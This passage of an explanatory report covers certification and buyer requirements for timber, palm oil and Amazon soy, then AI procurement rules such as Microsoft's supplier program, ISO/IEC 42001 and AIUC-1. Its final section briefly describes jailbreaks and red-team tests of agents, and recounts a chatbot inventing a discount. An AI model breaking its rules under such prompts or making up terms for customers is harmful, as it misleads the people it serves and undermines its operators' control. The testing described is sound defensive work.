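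The study therefore shows that the alternative market existed and what it required, but its interviews were not designed to show whether loggers with only Chinese customers managed their concessions well. Kaplinsky and colleagues also saw a benefit for small producers, who often can't afford to meet European standards and may find it easier to sell to a buyer with fewer requirements.

Gabon's 2001 forestry code required companies to process at least 75% of their wood in the country by 2012, but in 2007 they were still exporting 87% of it as raw logs. According to *The tropical timber industry in Gabon* (Terheggen 2011), how much wood companies processed depended on the law, the final market and who owned them. Chinese, Malaysian and Gabonese producers mainly cut logs for factories in China and did as little of the required processing as they could.

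### Indonesia's exporters

Indonesia's timber and clothing industries both relied on exports, and campaigners had criticised both for years. But Bartley (2010), in *Transnational Private Regulation in Practice*, found from fieldwork there that schemes run jointly by companies and campaigners had grown only a little in either industry. This is evidence against generalising from Gabon that certification spreads wherever producers depend on Western customers. To explain the limited growth, he looked at local law, relations between suppliers and buyers, and differences between environmental and labour politics.

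His finding weakens the simple version of the diversion argument. If exporters in Indonesia mostly stayed uncertified even though they depended on foreign buyers, less demanding customers can't be the whole explanation. A company may want a certificate but be unable to get one, for instance because ownership of the forest is disputed.

### Four ways to sell certified palm oil

Palm oil goes into instant noodles, chocolate, soap, cooking oil and diesel fuel. Most of the world's supply comes from Indonesia and Malaysia, where plantations have replaced large areas of forest. In 2004 a WWF-led coalition of companies and campaigners created the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which certifies plantations and mills using a model borrowed from forestry.

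Keeping certified oil apart is harder than keeping planks apart, because traders ship it in bulk and store it in shared tanks. RSPO therefore allows four kinds of sale:

| Kind of sale | What happens to the oil | What the buyer's product contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity preserved | Oil from one certified mill stays separate all the way | Oil from that mill |
| Segregated | Oil from several certified mills may mix, but never with ordinary oil | Only certified oil |
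| Mass balance | Certified and ordinary oil may mix, and each firm sells no more as certified than it bought | An unknown mixture |
| Credits, or "book and claim" | The producer sells the oil as ordinary and separately sells a credit for each certified tonne | Whatever oil the buyer finds |

For example, a refinery that pours 30 tonnes of certified oil and 70 tonnes of ordinary oil into one tank may sell 30 tonnes as mass balance, ignoring losses in refining, even though every tonne it sells has the same contents. A company can also combine methods. The Polish chocolate maker LOTTE Wedel is certified to buy both segregated and mass-balance oil. The goods it produces itself carry the mass-balance claim, presumably because it uses both oils, while goods it only distributes can keep the segregated claim.

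Credits require no chain of custody. A plantation in Sumatra can sell its oil to an Indian refinery and its credits to a German soap maker, whose own oil may come from land cleared last year. The soap maker rewards a better producer but requires nothing of its own supplier. A buyer that demands segregated oil, by contrast, imposes requirements on every refinery and trader between the mill and the factory, as FSC's unbroken chain does.

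Small farmers depend on credits because mills usually mix their fruit with everyone else's. According to RSPO, credits account for 68% of the sales of its certified independent smallholders. In 2024 buyers paid about $6.5 million for 284,188 of these credits (*RSPO Urges for Broader Smallholder Inclusion and Increased Technology Adoption*, Palm Oil Magazine, 2025), or about $23 each.

In the Netherlands, one of the most demanding markets, food companies processed about 435,000 tonnes of palm oil in 2024, and 83.5% of it was certified. Segregated oil made up 81% of the certified total and credits only 1%, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Share of sustainable palm oil rises to 83.5 percent*. The remaining 72,000 tonnes, which were uncertified, went mainly into products for export. Even within one country's food industry, companies seem to have used certified oil for customers who cared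 about certification and uncertified oil for many of those who didn't.

### Certified oil sold as ordinary oil

Certified plantations produce considerably more oil than buyers want as certified. RSPO gives these figures for 2024:

| | Million tonnes | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified oil produced | 16.2 | 20.1% of production |
| Oil used with a certified claim, including credits | 10.1 | 13.1% of consumption |
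| Difference | 6.1 | |

The difference is about 38% of certified output, and most of it presumably went to buyers who neither asked nor paid for certification. This estimate is indirect because members report their own consumption, about 5% of them did not report, and companies may be storing some of the oil. The amount of certified oil physically sold as ordinary oil is larger, since the 10.1 million tonnes include credits.

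The market as a whole therefore looks like the first case in the worked example. Of every 100 tonnes of palm oil, about 20 meet the standard, and buyers who demand certified oil want about 13. Their demand could rise by 60% before any more plantations had to certify, if the oil was in the right place and buyers accepted any of the four kinds of sale.

Buyers may still have had an effect. The example began with producers who complied before anyone asked, but palm oil companies could only get certified after RSPO had written its standard, and many presumably did so because European brands wanted it. A mill may also have to certify more than it can sell as certified, because RSPO certifies a mill together with the plantations that supply it. A company that wants to sell a third of a mill's oil to Europe can't certify only a third of the land.

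But the surplus gives the remaining producers little reason to get certified. According to RSPO's *Predicting the Unpredictable*, the certified share of world output rose from 15% in 2016 to 20% in 2023. It was still 20% in 2025 (RSPO, 2026). That report lists 16.2 million tonnes of certified oil as "sold" in 2025, but this is probably the amount produced, because RSPO gave the same figure for production in 2024, when members reported using far less.

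RSPO hopes that its members will certify the rest of their plantations, which would raise certified output to 31.4 million tonnes, or nearly 40% of the world's supply. If demand for certified oil stayed at 10.1 million tonnes, the surplus would more than triple.

### India and China

More than 90% of the palm oil used in North America, and in Europe outside biofuels, is covered by a certification claim, so any large increase in certified sales has to come from countries that buy little certified oil. In 2016 India imported 10 million tonnes of palm oil, more than the EU's 6.6 million or China's 5.1 million. Its imports had fallen to 7.8 million tonnes by 2024–25, but American officials cited by S&P Global expected 8.7 million in 2025–26.

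RSPO wanted certified palm oil to make up 30% of India's palm oil imports and 10% of China's by 2020. Schleifer and Sun (2018), in *Emerging markets and private governance*, found that RSPO was doing better in China, where its target was lower. They compared the two countries on eight conditions, using documents and more than 50 interviews and informal conversations.

| | India | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
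| Main use of palm oil | Cooking oil | Ingredients for processed food |
| Branding | About 89% of edible palm oil sold unbranded and unpacked | Mostly branded goods |
| Shops | Street markets and small family stores | Large supermarket chains |
| Main trade association | Did not support RSPO | Worked with RSPO |
| Government | Saw private standards mainly as trade barriers | Helped write a guide to sustainable palm oil |

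Consumer demand does not explain the difference, because hardly any shoppers in either country were asking for certified oil. In India certified oil cost $30 to $50 more per tonne, or 3 to 5 cents per kilogram. Schleifer and Sun thought that most Indian consumers could not absorb this. The premium is small, but a stallholder who sells oil by the scoop has no label to explain it, and customers can buy from the next stall. A noodle maker with a famous brand can spread the cost over thousands of packets and has a reputation to protect.

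Of Mayer and Gereffi's conditions for private rules, large lead firms and valuable brands fit this comparison well, but the third, activists who can pressure companies, does not. Indian campaigners had more freedom than Chinese ones, although the Indian government froze Greenpeace India's assets in 2015. Greenpeace's 2012 report on palm oil and deforestation did not lead to anything like B&Q's pledge. In China, where protests against companies were hardly possible, the Ministry of Commerce and its trade association introduced companies to the subject. Schleifer and Sun suggested that state support might substitute for protest, but they could not test this by comparing two countries that differ in so many ways.

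Later figures support their view of China. China used about 50,000 tonnes of certified oil in the mid-2010s, or around 1% of its imports, and about 550,000 tonnes in 2024, or 11.7% of its consumption. (The earlier figure is an estimate, and the later one includes credits.) China has therefore passed RSPO's 10% target, though perhaps not until after 2020, and partly because it used less palm oil. *Global Palm Oil Outlook 2025*, launched in June 2026 by the Dutch sustainable-trade organisation IDH, estimates that Chinese consumption fell by about 31% between 2019/20 and 2024/25. Without that fall, the same 550,000 tonnes would have been about 8% of consumption.

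IDH puts the certified share of India's palm oil at about 5%, far below the 30% target. That would be roughly 400,000 tonnes a year, compared with none physically on the Indian market in 2015, so the use of certified palm oil has grown in India too.

Even much faster growth in Indian and Chinese demand for certified palm oil could leave uncertified producers unaffected. If the certified share reached 30% in India and 50% in China at today's volumes, the two countries would need about 3.8 million more tonnes of certified oil. The existing surplus of about 6.1 million tonnes would cover that.

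### Indonesia's own demand

Indonesia produces 57% and uses 27% of the world's palm oil, according to the country's producers' association, quoted in Tridge's *Indonesia’s palm oil consumption surges as exports decline*. Indonesian consumption rose by about 39% in the five years that IDH covers. Much of the oil used there goes into diesel, because the government requires fuel companies to blend it in. In December 2025 the government planned to raise the required share to 50% in 2026, and analysts expected this to absorb nearly half of the country's crude palm oil (Tridge's *Firm demand to offset larger supplies in palm oil markets* (2025)).

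Foreign retailers have almost no influence over this oil, because no shopper chooses it and no brand is at risk. India and China consume nearly all the palm oil they import, and Indonesia burns a growing share of its own. Western companies have more influence over other goods that pass through Asia. Buyers of Chinese paper, for instance, often require the mills to use certified material, and a furniture chain could do the same with okoumé veneer.

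A producer that can't meet foreign requirements therefore has a large market at home. This matters most for small farmers. IDH estimates that they grow 35–40% of the world's palm oil but supply only about 8% of the certified oil. Many lack land documents or a direct link to a mill, so they can't meet the requirements even if they have cleared no forest, and they may be able to sell only to less demanding buyers.

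### One standard for every customer

A palm oil trader with one set of tanks may bring all its suppliers up to its strictest customer's standard, much as a merchant may stock only certified plywood to satisfy a public contract. If enough large companies did this, buyers in Europe could change how the palm oil eaten in India is produced.

Some companies apply one policy worldwide. Mars, the chocolate maker, said it had reached 100% certified palm oil across its global operations in 2013. Walmart promised sustainable palm oil for all its stores worldwide by 2015. Schleifer and Sun's interviewees said that promises by Walmart and other multinational retailers had done much to spread certification in China, because local suppliers had to buy certified oil to keep their orders. COFCO, a Chinese state-owned trader, announced that it would switch entirely to sustainable palm oil by 2025.

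Wilmar and Cargill, two of the largest traders supplying India, had publicly promised to buy sustainable palm oil. In 2016 Wilmar owned 13 of the 70 RSPO-certified facilities in China, but certified oil had made almost no progress in India. Both companies seem to have sold certified oil to customers who wanted it and ordinary oil to the rest, so a trader's global policy did not set a standard for all its customers.

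However, the share of palm oil that is certified could miss part of what traders do. Cargill and others also promised to stop buying palm oil linked to deforestation, certified or not. If a trader enforced that promise with every supplier, uncertified oil sold in India could still come from plantations that had stopped clearing forest. The trader would have to drop suppliers who broke the rule, but they could still sell to a trader with no such rule.

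### Trade ahead of Europe's deforestation law

An EU law will require importers of palm oil, timber and several other goods to show that the goods don't come from recently deforested land. Exporters may respond by sending compliant oil to Europe and the rest elsewhere. At the end of 2025 the analyst Sathia Varqa expected the palm oil trade to become more polarised in 2026, with India as the main source of demand and Europe tightening its rules (Palm Oil Magazine, *India Predicted to Lead Global Palm Oil Demand in 2026*, 2026). IDH warns of a split between regulated and conventional markets. Both are predictions rather than measurements of past shipments.

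European consumption has already fallen by about 44% between 2019/20 and 2024/25, but this is weak evidence of rerouting because Chinese consumption fell by 31% over the same period with no such law. Indonesia's producers say that palm oil became more expensive than its rivals and that buyers switched to soybean oil. Indonesia's fuel policy also keeps more oil at home, regardless of European rules. Records for individual mills would be more convincing. They could show whether mills that used to supply Rotterdam diverted their oil to India and went on clearing forest at the same rate, or kept their European customers and stopped clearing because of the law.

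## The Amazon soy pact and the missed 2020 pledges, 2006 to 2026

A palm oil mill that can't satisfy European buyers can sell to India or to Indonesia's fuel companies. From 2006 until the start of 2026, soy farmers in the Brazilian Amazon had far less choice, because companies that handled about 90% of the region's soy trade had agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land. The agreement, called the Soy Moratorium, had no label or certificates. It probably saved a good deal of forest. It collapsed within days after a state government cut member companies' tax benefits.

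### From a port protest to a purchasing ban

The Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometres of forest in 2003–04. On 1 May 2004 people protested at a new grain terminal in the river port of Santarém owned by Cargill, the largest American grain trader, according to Mongabay (2017). Two years later Greenpeace's *Eating up the Amazon* accused fast-food restaurants and supermarkets, as well as agribusiness, of a "forest crime". The restaurants bought soy only indirectly, through meat from animals that ate it, but they had brands that a campaign could damage.

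The report, published in May 2006, also linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of clearing. By July, Brazil's associations of vegetable oil companies (Abiove) and grain exporters (ANEC) had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared parts of the Amazon. The timing makes the campaign's influence easier to see here than in B&Q's case. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the traders kept renewing the ban until they extended it indefinitely in 2016. They also excused two years of clearing by moving the cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008, to match a new version of Brazil's Forest Code.

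A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies ran the checks each year:

1. It commissioned maps of soy fields in Amazon municipalities with a sizeable soy area, usually more than 5,000 hectares.
2. It compared new fields with the government's satellite record of forest clearing since the cut-off date.
3. It used the public land registry, satellite data and field visits to identify the farms that had broken the rule.
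4. It put those farms on a list, which traders had to consult before buying.

The group looked only at clearings larger than 25 hectares, but the municipalities it monitored had 98% of the Amazon's soy area in 2018/19, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Heilmayr and colleagues cite the group's own finding that 64,316 hectares of soy, or 1.4% of all soy grown in the Amazon, were planted in breach of the pact.

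A figure for 2018 is higher, at about 88,000 hectares. One likely reason for the breaches is that traders also bought from middlemen. Only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date and the pact's rules into their contracts with these middlemen, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. A farmer on the list could therefore sell to a local merchant, who might mix the soy with other farmers' soy.

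### Why the pact needed no label

The soy traders refused non-compliant soy at its first sale and treated everything they bought as acceptable, so they didn't need a label. Farmers did not have to hire auditors, and nobody had to keep compliant soy in separate silos or persuade shoppers to pay extra for it. The traders' hold over farmers secured compliance, as retailers' buying power did for timber and fish.

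The rule was also unusually easy to check. Satellite images can show whether a soy field was still forest in 2008, while an auditor has to visit a forest to judge whether its owner manages it well.

The pact could discourage clearing even by people who never planned to grow soy. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing a hectare costs $1,000, and that the land is then worth $800 as pasture or $2,000 as soy land. Without the pact, a rancher can clear the hectare, graze cattle for a few years, and sell it to a soy grower at a profit. The pact also covered pasture cleared after the cut-off date. If traders will never buy soy from that land, it is worth only $800, and the rancher loses money by clearing it.

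### How much forest it saved

Before the pact, 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. Afterwards only about 1% did, although the soy area more than doubled, according to research by Holly Gibbs and colleagues that Mongabay (2015) reported. This shows that farmers largely obeyed the rule, but not that the rule reduced deforestation overall. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, while the government created reserves, raised penalties, restricted credit to farmers who broke forest law and blacklisted the municipalities with the most clearing.

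To separate the pact's effect from other influences, Heilmayr and colleagues used the limits of its coverage. It applied to the Amazon forest but not to the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna and woodland, and to soy but not to cattle. Their satellite data covered 279,360 points in the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado and where many of the same government policies applied in both areas. The table gives the yearly rate of clearing on land suitable for soy.

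| | Before the pact | 2006–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Nearby Cerrado | 2.7% | about 1.3% |

On land suitable for soy, clearing fell in both the Amazon and the Cerrado, but by about 0.7 percentage points more in the Amazon. Stricter policing across the Amazon might have caused the extra fall, so the study made the same comparison on land unsuitable for soy. There the Amazon's rate fell by only 0.13 points more than the Cerrado's, which could easily be chance. Combining the two comparisons in a triple-differences model gives an estimated reduction of 0.66 points a year, plus or minus 0.32. Over a decade that is about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000, and 35% less clearing than there would have been without the pact.

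That was only about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on the Amazon's soy land, so government policy and market conditions probably explain most of it. The pact also depended on the state, because the traders relied on satellites and a land registry that the government had paid for. It had no measurable effect in places that the working group did not monitor and where farms were not in the registry. Registration without the pact had no measurable effect either. Where farms were registered and the group was monitoring, clearing fell by 1.53 points a year, more than twice the average effect.

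A later estimate is much lower. *'Deforestation-free' supply chain pledges have barely impacted forest clearance in the Amazon* (2022) reports that soy companies' pledges reduced tree clearing there by 1.6%, or 2,300 square kilometres, between 2006 and 2015. The estimates probably differ mainly because the lower one comes from tracing traders' soy back to its source, while Heilmayr and colleagues counted all clearing on land suitable for soy, including clearing for pasture. TABLE, a food research platform, summarises a study of the same years which found that the pact reduced direct clearing for soy by 57% in the municipalities it covered. That is compatible with a small reduction in total clearing, because soy was only one cause of it.

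### Whether the clearing moved elsewhere

The pact might also have displaced clearing, which soy researchers call leakage. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in clearing in the Cerrado near the Amazon's edge, in unmonitored parts of the Amazon, or for purposes other than soy. However, they could not rule out displacement to more distant places.

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, tried to include those places. They used an economic model of world agriculture to simulate what happens when farmers in some areas can no longer turn forest into soy fields. These are their results for the pact between 2011 and 2016:

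| | Hectares |
| --- | --- |
| Clearing avoided where the pact applied | 409,000 |
| Extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil | about 215,000 |
| Extra clearing in other countries | about 13,000 |
| Forest saved worldwide | 180,000 |

More than half of the benefit disappears, mainly because the model restricted only the municipalities where committed traders had at least 75% of the market, which contained 10% of Brazil's forest. Little clearing moved abroad, because American farmers replaced much of the missing soy by planting more on existing farmland.

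The studies disagree about displacement within Brazil, and neither settles the question. Heilmayr and colleagues measured real clearing but couldn't detect effects spread thinly across the country through prices. Villoria and colleagues modeled those effects, but their result depends on their assumptions about how farmers react to prices. Even by the more pessimistic estimate, the world has more forest than it would have had without the pact.

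### The pledges for 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, adopted a broader goal than the soy traders had: zero net deforestation in its members' supply chains by 2020. The word "net" meant that a company could in principle offset cleared rainforest with new plantations. Unlike the soy pact, the pledge had no cut-off date, single map or list of excluded farms, and it left members to decide how to carry it out and what to report. The members missed the target. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose from 4,500 square kilometres a year in 2012 to 9,800 in 2019, although much of that had nothing to do with the Forum's members.

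Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the Forum's pledge on its own, but researchers have studied individual companies' zero-deforestation promises from the same period. In the Cerrado, seven companies that covered 66% of soy production had made such promises, and none appears to have fully kept them, according to TABLE's summary. If they had, clearing for soy there could have been 46% lower between 2006 and 2015.

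Palm oil companies in Indonesia did better at keeping their promises, but it is unclear whether the promises mattered. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) compared plantations linked to mill owners that had made a zero-deforestation commitment with plantations linked to owners that had not, in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*.

| Yearly clearing for oil palm | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 |
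| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner made a commitment | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| Owner made no commitment | 7.12% | 0.62% |

Companies could truthfully report that their plantations had almost stopped clearing forest, but plantations without a commitment had almost stopped too. Stigler and colleagues attribute the fall to economic conditions and government policy, which left growers less reason and less ability to clear. The commitments may have more effect when palm oil prices make clearing attractive again, but data from these years can't show whether they will.

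Stigler and colleagues could say less about refiners that bought from a mill without owning it. Trade between a refiner and a mill had only a 47% chance of continuing from one year to the next, so a mill could supply a refiner with a commitment one year and a less demanding refiner the next. Nearly all the soy traders, by contrast, refused to buy from farms on the list.

Some companies have since weakened their promises. In July 2026 JBS, the world's largest meat producer, retreated from its pledge to reach net-zero deforestation by 2040, according to Grist's *Without stronger government action, Brazil's low deforestation in the Amazon*. JBS's chief sustainability officer had already said the pledge was only an aspiration.

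### What the farmers objected to

The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the rest. A farmer with 1,000 hectares of forest may legally clear 200, but under the pact almost no major trader would buy soy grown on that land. Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, complained that multinational companies had imposed a stricter rule than Brazil's elected lawmakers. It also said the pact hurt small and medium-sized producers most, presumably because large farms tend to have more land cleared before 2008.

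Defenders of the pact reply that few farmers lost much. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimated that landowners had legally cleared only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since 2008, most of it on properties that grew no soy. Another 1.7 million hectares of suitable land were already open, according to Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026). Rausch and Reis's team included staff of WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which supported the pact. Their figures suggest that the burden fell on few farmers, but it may still have been heavy for them.

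### When a buying policy becomes a boycott

A trader may normally decide on its own not to buy from a farm. If that trader has 10% of the market, the farmer can sell to another. But if competitors with 90% of the market agree to refuse the same farmers, competition authorities may see a collective boycott, a form of cartel. The traders' large combined market share made the soy ban effective but also exposed it to this legal risk. Separate decisions would be legally safer, but farmers could then sell the same soy elsewhere much more easily.

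Farm groups and committees of Brazil's Congress took this argument to Cade, the country's competition authority. In August 2025 its investigators opened a case against Abiove, ANEC and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the pact or pay R$250,000 a day. A federal court lifted the order a few days later, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse.

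The companies' defenders pointed to the pact's environmental purpose and to the involvement of the government and campaigners. They also had some economic evidence. A buyers' cartel should push prices down, but Rausch and colleagues found no such effect when they compared municipalities under the pact with neighbouring ones outside it. This is good evidence against the claim that traders were underpaying farmers in general, but it is less relevant to the farmers on the list, because the average price of soy doesn't include soy that nobody would buy.

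De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, objected that Cade's action implied protecting the environment was the state's job alone. They wanted Brazil to keep the pact and close its loopholes.

Brazil's Supreme Court began to consider the question in March 2026 and paused while the two sides tried to reach a settlement. They failed, and on 12 August the court voted six to three to uphold the pact and ordered Cade to drop its case. Justice Flávio Dino, whose opinion prevailed, called the pact a legitimate use of companies' freedom to choose what they buy, and saw no competition offence in it. Justice Dias Toffoli considered it a cartel but thought that Cade should decide, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Cade dropped the case in September without ruling on whether the pact broke competition law, and rejected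 the growers' final appeal on 7 October. It has never said how it would judge another such agreement.

### Why the traders left

By the time the court upheld the pact, most of the traders had already left it. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, and neighbouring Rondônia passed laws that denied tax benefits and public land to companies in agreements that restricted farming more than the law did. Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law for a time, but it took effect on 1 January 2026. Four days later Abiove announced it was leaving the pact, and Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi left with it (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

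The tax law explains their exit better than the cartel case does. Dino had frozen Cade's proceedings in November 2025, so the companies faced no immediate penalty from the authority when they left. They also did not come back when the court removed the competition-law threat in August. Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*).

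The same ruling upheld the state laws. Dino reasoned that companies may buy as strictly as they like, but a state may also decide who gets its tax breaks. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, thought the laws unconstitutional, arguing that governments must not use taxes to punish companies that protect the environment more than the law requires. The court's one limit was that cuts to the tax breaks may take effect only in the following year or after 90 days, depending on the case (Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*).

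Under the laws, any trader that stayed in the pact would have paid more tax than rivals that left, and would have been unable to buy soy that those rivals could now accept. The pact had held together partly because its members shared the cost of refusing soy, but Mato Grosso put those that stayed at a disadvantage to those that left. The court's ruling would let traders start again, but the growers' association in Mato Grosso has promised to fight any similar agreement.

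### What may happen to the forest

Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of clearing over ten years. A preliminary study by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, a Brazilian non-profit, estimated that it could increase Amazon deforestation by up to 30% by 2045. An Environment Ministry official disputed that figure, saying he did not know whether it accounted for companies' own commitments or foreign laws against deforestation, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. He also noted that legal clearing, which the pact restricted but the Forest Code allows, made up only 10–15% of forest loss.

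Amazon deforestation was at its lowest level in a decade in mid-2026, but the traders had left the pact only months earlier, too recently for that figure to show much about the effect of their exit. Ane Alencar, the institute's director of science, expects farmers to plant soy on pasture cleared since 2008 and ranchers to move their cattle to new frontiers, so the first effect may not be new soy fields in the forest.

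European rules could replace part of the pact. Villoria and colleagues estimated that if every company exporting Brazilian soy to the EU had stopped buying from newly cleared land between 2011 and 2016, about 398,000 hectares of forest would have survived worldwide, more than twice the pact's own effect. They assumed that these companies would apply the rule to all the soy they bought, because keeping compliant soy separate is expensive. If the companies instead applied it only to soy bound for Europe, the effect would probably be much smaller, since in 2017 the EU took 9% of Brazil's soy exports and China took 82%.

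## What companies and governments require when they buy AI, 2023 to 2026

A company that buys AI may set dozens of requirements for its supplier, most of which protect the company or its customers, whereas Brazil's soy traders had one main requirement for farmers, that they had not cleared their fields since 2008.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent for customer service, meaning software that can take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answer questions. The bank could ask the supplier about three separate matters:

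- **Its own data and liability.** Will the supplier keep account records secure, and who pays if they leak?
- **The behaviour of the product.** Will the agent invent terms that the bank never offered? A judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) recounts.
- **Dangers to outsiders.** Could the model underneath the agent help a stranger attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon?

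A leak or an invented refund costs the bank money, but the bank probably loses nothing if a stranger misuses the same model through someone else's account. It therefore has little commercial reason to ask about such misuse.

### Microsoft's rules for its suppliers

Large companies asked software suppliers for proof of security long before they bought generative AI. The usual evidence is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes and tests a supplier's controls, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. Both cover how a company protects information, and they would be much the same for a supplier that didn't sell AI.

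Microsoft added a section on AI to its supplier requirements in 2024. Schellman, a firm that audits suppliers against them, called the new version arguably the largest update since 2018. According to Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the process now works like this:

1. The supplier fills in a profile of the data it handles and says whether it provides AI systems.
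2. Every year it declares, within 90 days of Microsoft's request, that it meets the requirements for that profile.
3. If it provides AI, it also needs outside evidence. It can hire an assessor to check it against the AI section or submit a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.
4. Microsoft gives the supplier a green or red status. Its purchasing tools check the status and won't let a new order go ahead while it is red.

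The supplier pays for the assessment. The assessor's letter must not list any unmet requirements, so the supplier has to fix problems before sending it. Microsoft's rule is stricter than Home Depot's preference for certified wood "wherever feasible", because individual buyers at Microsoft can't order from a supplier that hasn't complied. A weakness is that suppliers choose their own profiles, although Microsoft's staff can hire them only for work that the profile covers.

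The rules apply to companies that develop AI and to companies that install or run someone else's. The current version (Microsoft, 2026) requires suppliers to define acceptable error rates for each intended use, document foreseeable failures and have a plan for switching features off. Suppliers must also defend the system against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. If a supplier finds that its system is unfit for an intended use, it must tell customers and either fix the problem or stop that use.

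In the October 2024 version, Microsoft (2024) required suppliers to carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to fix what they found before deployment. Microsoft removed this requirement in March 2026, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), which describes the revision as mostly consolidation. Suppliers must still document risk assessments and defences against jailbreaks, but they no longer have to show that anybody attacked the system before deployment. Microsoft could make the change alone because this is its own code of conduct, not a shared standard.

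A new clause bars Microsoft's suppliers from using AI for any "Prohibited Practice" in their work for the company, presumably meaning the uses that the EU's AI Act bans. The clause protects some outsiders from systems designed for those uses, but it does not address what a stranger might do with a capable model.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company behind the product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Auditors examine the company's risk management, accountability and monitoring, and whether it keeps verifiable records. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or list what a model must refuse to do. It requires the company to assess how its systems might affect individuals and society, but the company decides what to do about most of what it finds.

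It resembles the part of a forest audit that covers plans and procedures, where Garforth and Thornber found most of the changes in British forests. A company can hold the certificate and still sell a bad product, provided it has a proper process for noticing and correcting the fault.

Very different kinds of companies have obtained ISO 42001 certificates. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Unico adds ISO 42001 AI governance certification to identity platform* names four holders that sell identity checks or biometrics: Unico, Suprema, Facewatch and Daon. Unico's certificate, from the German auditor TÜV Rheinland, covers the management system behind its face-recognition platform, not how often the platform mistakes one person for another.

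Biometric Update also describes AI governance as becoming a procurement requirement, but its evidence is that several vendors have certificates. It does not name a customer that refused to buy without one. The vendors may have certified because buyers demanded it, or because they hoped to gain an advantage over competitors, as the first plywood mill did in the earlier example.

### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

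A newer certificate, AIUC-1, examines the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the company has raised about €47 million and consulted around 250 security and risk managers on the standard.

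Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing, gives 51 requirements for AIUC-1 in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Certification takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The company and the auditor first agree which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. An accredited firm then checks the company's evidence, including production code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), one such firm. BSI offers the audit of policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

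AIUC runs the technical tests itself. It puts the agent through about 5,000 scenarios designed to make it break its rules, invent facts or leak data. AI systems run and analyse the tests, and people make the final judgement. The company repeats the audit every year and the testing at least every quarter, which matters because a supplier can replace the model inside an agent without changing the agent's name.

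Passing a set of tests is good evidence that an agent doesn't fail often, but weak evidence that it has no rare failures. If an agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate on similar requests would probably be below 0.06%, because at that rate the chance of 5,000 clean results is only about 5%. But an agent that handles 100,000 such requests a month could still fail 60 times. A bank can tolerate 60 wrong refunds, but if the failure is helping somebody build a weapon, even one may be unacceptable. Real attackers may also try things that the testers did not think of.

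Sensiba's first full audit was of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Cursor, a coding assistant, also has the certificate, according to PowerToFly. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned web page on ai-era.pages.dev, also lists the customer-service agent Fin, the voice company ElevenLabs and the automation company UiPath. All of these companies sell agents to other businesses, which might ask for the certificate. A certificate for one agent doesn't cover the company's others, as with Gibson's guitars.

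AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the tests, jobs that forest certification splits between separate bodies. It also has an insurance business. The worry is that it earns more if more agents pass. The founders answer that AIUC would lose money on a certified agent that went wrong. This holds only for losses that its policies cover, and those are unlikely to include most of the harm from a large disaster.

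In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a partnership with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Accountants already produce the SOC 2 reports that software buyers ask for, so the AICPA could help AIUC-1 reach those buyers quickly. Bramwell says the new certification covers "business risk", meaning mainly the customer's risk.

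### What insurers ask for

An insurer could refuse to cover an uncertified AI agent, as it might refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. A company that needed insurance would then need the certificate, even if no customer had asked for one. AIUC's business depends partly on this idea.

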